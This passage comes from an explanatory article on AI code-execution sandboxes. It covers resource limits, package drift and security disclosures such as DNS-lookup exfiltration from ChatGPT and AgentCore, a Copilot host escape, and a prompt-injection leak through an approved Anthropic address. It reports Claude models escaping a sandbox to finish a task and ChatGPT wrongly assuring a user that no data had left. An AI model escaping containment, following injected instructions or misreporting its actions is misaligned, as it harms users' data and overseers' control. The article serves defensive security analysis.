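The puzzle was designed to require keeping a record, and the collapse did not appear in two other puzzles where the agents seldom or never reached the limit on calls. The instructions also differed between the two kinds of sandbox, so persistence may not explain the whole effect. Large commercial models may adapt better than an 8-billion-parameter one. Still, the result gives developers who run one company's model in another company's sandbox good reason to tell the model what will persist and to check that it behaves accordingly.

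### Memory and time limits

The resources given to a container can also affect a model's performance. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources, more than the gap between some of the top models on public rankings. If resources made no difference, a 6-point difference would occur less than 1% of the time.

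According to ZenML's summary of the study, Anthropic's system had treated the resources listed for each task as both a guaranteed amount and a hard limit. Under a hard limit, correct code can crash if it briefly needs more memory, which can easily happen when it installs a large package or runs a full set of tests.

The products differ by more than this. Claude's API container has 5 GiB of memory, the container in OpenAI's shell example has 1 GB, and the sandboxes for Google's managed agents had 16 GB at launch. These differences probably have some effect on demanding tasks, but nobody seems to have compared the products to find out.

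Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. Each task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. The benchmark's maintainers also treat any change in resources as a reason to rerun the tests, so that nobody compares scores from containers of different sizes.

### Slower answers and changing packages

Running code usually takes more tokens, though not always. Cheng and colleagues report that the sandbox cut total token use to between 49% and 84% of the original amount for the four models they measured. The saving came entirely from tasks with long documents, which models could search without reading in full. Qwen3-Coder's token use on those tasks fell from about 103,000 to 13,000. On the other five kinds of task combined, all four models used more tokens with the sandbox, from about 1.2 times as many for MiniMax-M2 and Kimi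 K2 to almost six times as many for Qwen3-Coder.

Running the programs took less than 4% of the total time in that study, so most of the delay came from the model's extra turns. In bug repair, where test suites can be slow, Claude Code took about twice as long and used more than twice as many tokens when it could run code freely. Codex took about the same time either way. OpenCode did best when the researchers limited it to one test run, possibly because long test reports otherwise filled its context window.

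Idle containers are cheap for the company that runs them. Cheng and colleagues found that an idle container used about 50 MB of memory and a busy one 200 MB, so 512 busy containers took up only 5% of a large AI server's memory. Customers may notice billing minimums, such as Anthropic's five-minute minimum, more.

Packages also change over time. If the shop owner's library has to be reinstalled on the second day, she may get a newer version and a slightly different forecast. Asking for a specific version avoids this, as long as the packages it depends on also stay the same. Old software can quickly stop working. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt past versions of projects for BeyondSWE, only about 1,000 of about 7,000 candidate tasks that involved upgrading a library ended up with a working environment and stable tests.

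The same drift affects benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some came from outside packages that had changed since the benchmark's release, and others from unclear instructions or faulty tests. Fixing the defects raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents.

Anthropic warns developers who use Claude that a model with two places to run code may also mix them up. Developers can create a second environment unintentionally by adding the current web search or web fetch tool to an application that already gives Claude a command line on the developer's own machine. Anthropic recommends having Claude pass results between the two environments explicitly. It does not publish how often the confusion occurs.

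## How the differences affect security

Hostile code can get into a sandbox through a prompt injection or a malicious package, and occasionally a model causes trouble without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

The harm can take three forms. Code can damage or take over the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. It can reach the data of another customer of the same service. Or it can send private data out of the sandbox. Packages, network access and persistence affect these risks differently:

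| Choice | Harm to the host | Reaching another customer's data | Private data leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of packages | Slightly lower, because hostile code has fewer programs to use | Little effect | Slightly lower, because the model cannot add a malicious package |
| Package proxy | Slightly higher, because code can attack the proxy | Higher if customers share the proxy | Much lower than with open access, but not zero |
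| Allowlist | Little effect | Little effect | Lower, depending on what the approved sites can do |
| Open network access | Higher, because an attacker can direct the code from outside | Little effect | Highest |
| Long persistence | Higher, because an attacker has more time | Higher if a session goes to the wrong user | Higher, because more data builds up |

The table is a judgement based on published designs and the disclosures below, not on measurements. The choice of packages is the hardest to assess. A fixed set lets the vendor check every version, but one compromised package would reach every customer. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) counted more than 270 third-party packages in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter.

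### Harm to the host

In April 2025 Microsoft gave the business version of its Copilot assistant a Python sandbox. Researchers at Eye Security soon found a way to get root access (full administrator rights) inside the container. According to *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025), this gained them nothing, because they found no useful files or logs and Microsoft had patched every known way out of the container. Eye Security reported the flaw on 18 April, and Microsoft confirmed a fix on 25 July. Microsoft rated the flaw as moderate, which was too low for a payment, but credited Eye Security on its acknowledgements page.

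The rating seems fair. A sandbox is meant to run untrusted code, and root access in a disposable container does little harm if the container has no network connection and holds only the user's own files. OpenAI's bug bounty rules, quoted in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (Willison, 2024), similarly treated running code inside Code Interpreter as an intended feature. They required researchers to show that their code was running outside the sandbox.

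In August 2026, Lahav, a researcher at Rubrik, reported in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that code could escape Copilot's sandbox and take full control of the host through a flaw in one of Microsoft's supporting services. The sandbox had no internet access, but the host did, so the escape also bypassed the network block.

In Lahav's demonstration, a user gives Copilot an ordinary-looking Word document that contains an attacker's hidden instructions. The attacker can then send prompts to that user's Copilot and read the answers. Copilot can search the user's email, files and calendar, and most of that data never enters the sandbox. Lahav recorded the demonstration after Microsoft had fixed the flaw and so had to simulate the attacker's internet connection.

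Lahav also looked for other customers' sessions on the host but could not reach any. The flaw affected three more Microsoft products, including dynamic sessions, the Azure service behind Copilot's sandbox. Microsoft received the report on 10 February 2026 and had fixed the escape by mid-April. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and Microsoft paid $48,000 for the report.

Prasakis was right that isolation and network control serve different purposes, but in Copilot the network block depended on the isolation. Blocking the host's network access as well would have limited the damage, though the host needs some connections to download software and receive instructions.

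Anthropic's engineers found that established isolation software, such as gVisor and the programs that run virtual machines, had been dependable in their products, and that the failures were in parts they had built themselves. Copilot and AgentCore fit this pattern. The Copilot escape went through a supporting service, and BeyondTrust praised the strong isolation of AgentCore's Firecracker microVMs in the same report that revealed a leak. Customers therefore need to know more than whether a vendor uses containers or microVMs.

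Vendors also have to plan for models that are good at finding such flaws. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues updated *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) after Claude Mythos Preview saturated their public benchmark for container escapes.

### Data crossing between customers

Separate containers are the usual way to keep customers apart, but they don't help if the containers share another resource or if a session goes to the wrong person. Azure relies on its customers' software to attach the right session identifier to each request.

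*ChatGPT*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a milder problem from 2024. OpenAI gave each user a separate container, but all the custom GPTs a person used shared it. If someone uploaded a contract in an ordinary chat and then opened a stranger's GPT, that GPT could read or overwrite the contract. Users could not reach one another's containers, but files from one task were still there when code for another ran, and someone other than the files' owner might have written the instructions for the later task. OpenAI fixed this in May.

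In September 2026 the security company Check Point reported a more serious gap in the isolation between ChatGPT accounts. Containers belonging to different accounts cannot contact each other or the open internet. But according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, they all got packages from the same internal service, and data could pass through it from one account's container to another's. A machine-generated analysis by OffSeq lists emails, conversation history and files among the data at risk, depending on what the victim's session could access.

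ChatGPT's package proxy is still much safer than an open connection for most purposes, but it added a component that every customer's code could use. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that one of its own test environments, whose only permitted network path was a package proxy, did not stay isolated.

Vendors can reduce this risk by giving each customer a separate proxy or by making a shared one strictly read-only. Separate proxies cost more to run and would have to download the same popular packages many times. A shared read-only proxy is cheaper, but it is still a complicated program that hostile code can contact, so the vendor has to keep it patched.

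### Two leaks from closed sandboxes

In March 2026, Check Point and BeyondTrust reported the same kind of security gap in ChatGPT's sandbox and AgentCore's Sandbox mode, whose vendors had described them as closed. Both sandboxes blocked ordinary internet connections but did not fully block domain name lookups, the requests programs make to find a website's numerical address, so data could leave through those lookups.

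OpenAI had said that ChatGPT's sandbox could not make direct outbound network requests. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) reports that a single malicious prompt could start a leak that continued for the rest of the conversation. The leak could include the user's messages, text from uploaded files, and the model's conclusions. An attacker might want the conclusions most, since a short summary of a contract can be more useful than the whole document. The same flaw let an attacker run commands in the container.

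For its demonstration, Check Point built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, the patient's name and the model's medical assessment arrived on the researchers' server. The user saw no warning or request for approval. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not. According to Check Point, the model operated on the assumption that the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not identify this as an external transfer.

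OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. That is somewhat reassuring, but users had no way to notice a leak, so they would not have complained about one.

Amazon had promised more than OpenAI, advertising Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". Any data that the interpreter's role allowed the code to read was at risk. In its demonstration, BeyondTrust retrieved made-up customer records, access keys and revenue figures from S3 storage while the sandbox reported having no network access.

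Amazon took much longer to settle on a response:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the gap to AWS |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its report |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the gap |

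The lasting fix came 226 days after the researcher reported the flaw. AWS scored the flaw at 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher a $100 voucher for its merchandise shop. It maintained publicly that its services were "operating as expected", because Sandbox mode needed lookups to use S3. In its revised documentation, AWS promises only "limited external network access". It advised customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode, which connects the sandbox to a private network that they control.

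The new wording was more accurate, but a customer who had already set up an interpreter would have had to reread the documentation to learn of the change. Check Point does not say when it sent its own report to OpenAI, so it is impossible to compare the two companies' response times.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found the AgentCore gap independently and reported it in November 2025. It pointed out that customers who trusted the word "sandbox" often gave the code broad permissions that they would never have granted to code with open internet access. Falsely promising isolation can therefore do more harm than admitting that the code can contact the internet, since a company that knows about the connection has a reason not to give the code access to payroll files.

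Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that AWS's fix for the lookups works, but adds that code in Sandbox mode can still send data to S3 storage owned by someone outside the customer's organization. Sonrai does not consider this a flaw, because S3 access is a documented feature and AWS cannot know which storage each customer needs. Sonrai recommends VPC mode with rules that name the permitted storage buckets.

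Tests by haitmg.pl in April 2026 found that Sandbox mode had become much stricter, but that VPC mode was still open to the lookup problem unless the customer added a firewall for lookups. A company that followed AWS's advice and switched to VPC mode without adding this firewall could still have been exposed.

### A leak through an approved address

Claude's app had a different problem, because its network rules worked as Anthropic intended. On individual plans, code in the app's container could contact a short list of approved package sources and two Anthropic addresses. In October 2025, Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that one of the Anthropic addresses could be used to store a user's private data in a stranger's account.

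A prompt injection could start the leak, for example from a document that a user asked Claude to summarise. In his demonstration, Rehberger obtained the user's most recent conversation, which was not in the document. A single file could hold up to 30 MB, enough for a great many chats. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes that the attack needed network access, which was on by default on certain plans. Claude also refused many of Rehberger's attempts before he found a version that worked.

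Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying the problem was out of scope because it concerned the model's safety. Rehberger disagreed and argued that the default network setting was a security vulnerability. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that reports like his were in scope and that it had closed this one by mistake.

Anthropic's advice to watch what Claude does would have been poor protection here. A user who asked for a summary had little reason to look at the code, and the setting's name, "Package managers only", suggested that data could not go anywhere else.

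The problem then appeared in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work on a user's own computer. In January, Willison (2026) wrote in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the company Prompt Armor had found that files could be sent from Cowork to the same approved destination. In its May account, Anthropic describes a fix in which a proxy lets Cowork's code contact the service only with the credentials of the user's own session. Rehberger had suggested much the same fix the previous October. Anthropic does not make clear whether the Claude app also received it.

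Anthropic's engineers now think of an allowlist as a "capability grant", where before this they had thought of it as a filter on destinations. Anyone who approves a site also approves everything that code can do there. If a site allows both package downloads and file uploads, hostile code can use both. Rehberger thought it quite possible that other addresses on Anthropic's list had similar problems. OpenAI's advice to approve only domains where attackers cannot receive data therefore applies even to a vendor's own services.

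### Tests of harmful requests

Researchers have also tested whether models refuse to run harmful code. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested seven models from OpenAI and Google with 1,260 requests that would use a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. The models' hosted code interpreters were switched on, so the test recorded what happened when the code ran.

Sixty of the requests were direct. The other 1,200 came from 60 different tasks, each presented with 20 innocent-sounding explanations, such as a need to test a company's servers. Another model, GPT-4.1, sorted the results into six categories. The table combines three of them under "Other": asking for more information, offering a safer version, and writing code that did not do the task.

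| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Timed out | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% | 10.5% |

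These results cover only models that are no longer current, and they are hard to interpret. The o4-mini model had the most refusals but also completed the most tasks. Gemini's many timeouts may reflect Google's 30-second limit more than the models' behavior.

Chua concludes that disguising requests with innocent-sounding explanations substantially weakened the models' defences, but the evidence is mixed. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29.3% of the disguised requests timed out, compared with 6.7% of the direct ones, yet the model completed a larger share of the direct requests. The o4-mini model refused 7.4% of the disguised requests but none of the direct ones.

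It is also unclear how often a model should have refused. One task was to create a million small data tables and report how much memory they used, which a developer might well want to know. Chua kept the tasks within the usual limits of a hosted sandbox, so a completed task could simply mean that the sandbox handled a heavy job. A firm limit on memory and running time protects against this kind of harm better than the model's judgement does.

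CIRCLE did not test for data theft, prompt injection or sandbox escape, the problems reported in the disclosures above. Chua also left out Anthropic's and Mistral's interpreters, although the test software supported them.

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed CIRCLE and twelve other sets of malicious coding requests. The sets ranged from 100 to 12,662 prompts and used different definitions of harm. None came with a standard statistic for how often independent judges agreed on what counted as a refusal. Young and Moody therefore warn against comparing refusal rates across sets. A model may refuse 7% of requests in CIRCLE and far more in another set only because the other set's requests are more obviously criminal.

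Resistance to prompt injection matters more for data theft, and newer models are much better at it. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, the rate was about 5% to 6%.

Even a 0.1% success rate is significant for a popular product. Suppose an attacker who has no particular target sends one malicious document to each of 1,000 users, and each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

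The model's judgement is even less useful when the user passes on the malicious instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. The company repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out private credentials 24 times. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only limits on network access and on which files Claude could read would have stopped the leak, because the request appeared to come from a legitimate user.

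### Closed or controlled access

If models can't reliably refuse, the remaining protection has to come from the sandbox and its network rules. The strongest argument for a closed sandbox is that it works even when nobody recognises an attack. A prompt injection, a bad package or a user's mistake cannot make a program send a salary file to a stranger if the program has no network connection. A closed sandbox is also easier to check, because any connection is a sign that something is wrong.

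Rehberger takes a similar view of coding agents. "Do not trust the model output," he wrote. In The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he argues that the real security boundary is operating system isolation and control of outbound traffic.

The March disclosures weaken the argument but don't refute it. ChatGPT's sandbox and AgentCore's Sandbox mode leaked because they were not really closed, and both vendors closed the gap. But customers could not have learned about the gap from the documentation, and they might wrongly assume that the next "closed" sandbox had been tested more thoroughly. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Infosecurity Magazine that perimeter controls are "architecturally insufficient" for AI agents. That seems too strong, given that AWS's later fix stopped the leak through lookups.

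Supporters of controlled access argue that it makes agents more useful. An agent that maintains software has to download packages, and if a sandbox blocks them, developers will often run the agent somewhere less safe. Supporters also argue that a visible, approved connection is better than a hidden one. ChatGPT already lets users see the destination and the data before they agree to let a custom GPT send data to another company's service.

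Asking users for approval works well only when requests are rare. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. The company then added a sandbox that let the agent work freely within set limits, with the network off by default, which cut the number of requests by 84%. Tighter network limits thus made the agent both safer and more convenient, because it could do ordinary work without asking.

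Controlled access also depends on logging. AWS can record AgentCore activity in CloudTrail, its logging service, and OpenAI advises developers to review which sites their containers contact. Good records can reveal a program that contacts an unfamiliar site thousands of times. After an attack, they help a company work out what the attacker took and which passwords it needs to change.

A log cannot bring leaked data back, and it may not even show that anything went wrong. Anthropic's engineers note that once an agent has been tricked, the log may show only a "successful, authorized API call". In the Claude leak, the data went to an address that the product used all the time, so a record of domain names would have looked normal. To catch the leak, Anthropic would have needed to check whose account received the data, as it later built Cowork's proxy to do.

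Strong isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude also blocked that software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Eli Smadja, head of research at Check Point, told The Hacker News that organizations need "independent visibility and layered protection" between themselves and AI vendors. Check Point sells security products, so it benefits from this advice. Still, in both March cases outside researchers told customers about a weakness the vendor already knew of, which supports his point about independent checks.

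Keeping passwords and keys out of the sandbox helps with either approach, and Google and OpenAI now do this with proxies for some of their products. The Hacker News also reported a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that could have exposed the agent's GitHub token, which would have let an attacker read and change a victim's code. BeyondTrust reported the flaw in December 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 5 February 2026.

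Short-lived sandboxes also limit how much an attacker can find and how long a hidden instruction can last. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory or working files will load again each time the agent starts. A company that wants an agent to remember a project for months could keep the source code and test results but discard everything else between tasks. That would preserve most of the work, though an attacker could still hide instructions in the source code.

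For many tasks, it is fairly easy to choose how much network access to allow. A personnel department that wants to compare salaries needs a few common packages and no websites, so it loses almost nothing by using a closed sandbox. An agent that fixes bugs in a public project needs package registries and documentation, and most of the data it handles is already public. It can have wider network access as long as the keys that let it change the project stay outside the sandbox.

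Vendors' newer defaults do not follow this division closely. OpenAI's Agents API and Google's managed agents in the Gemini API start with the network open, whatever data the developer puts in them. In July 2026, Willison pointed out that switching the ChatGPT mobile app from "Chat" to "Work" removed the container's internet restriction. A user could easily switch to get a longer task done without realising that the same spreadsheet was now in a sandbox with internet access.

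Tasks that need both private data and the open web are difficult to secure. Suppose a shop's agent answers customers' emails by checking their orders and looking up deliveries on couriers' websites. A sandbox with no network access can't look up the deliveries, and an allowlist would have to include sites the shop doesn't control. The shop could instead use two sandboxes, one with the customer records and no network access, and one with web access and no customer records. Its own software would pass a tracking number to the web sandbox and accept only a delivery date in return. If the web sandbox could return free text, hidden instructions on a courier's page could reach the agent that holds the records.
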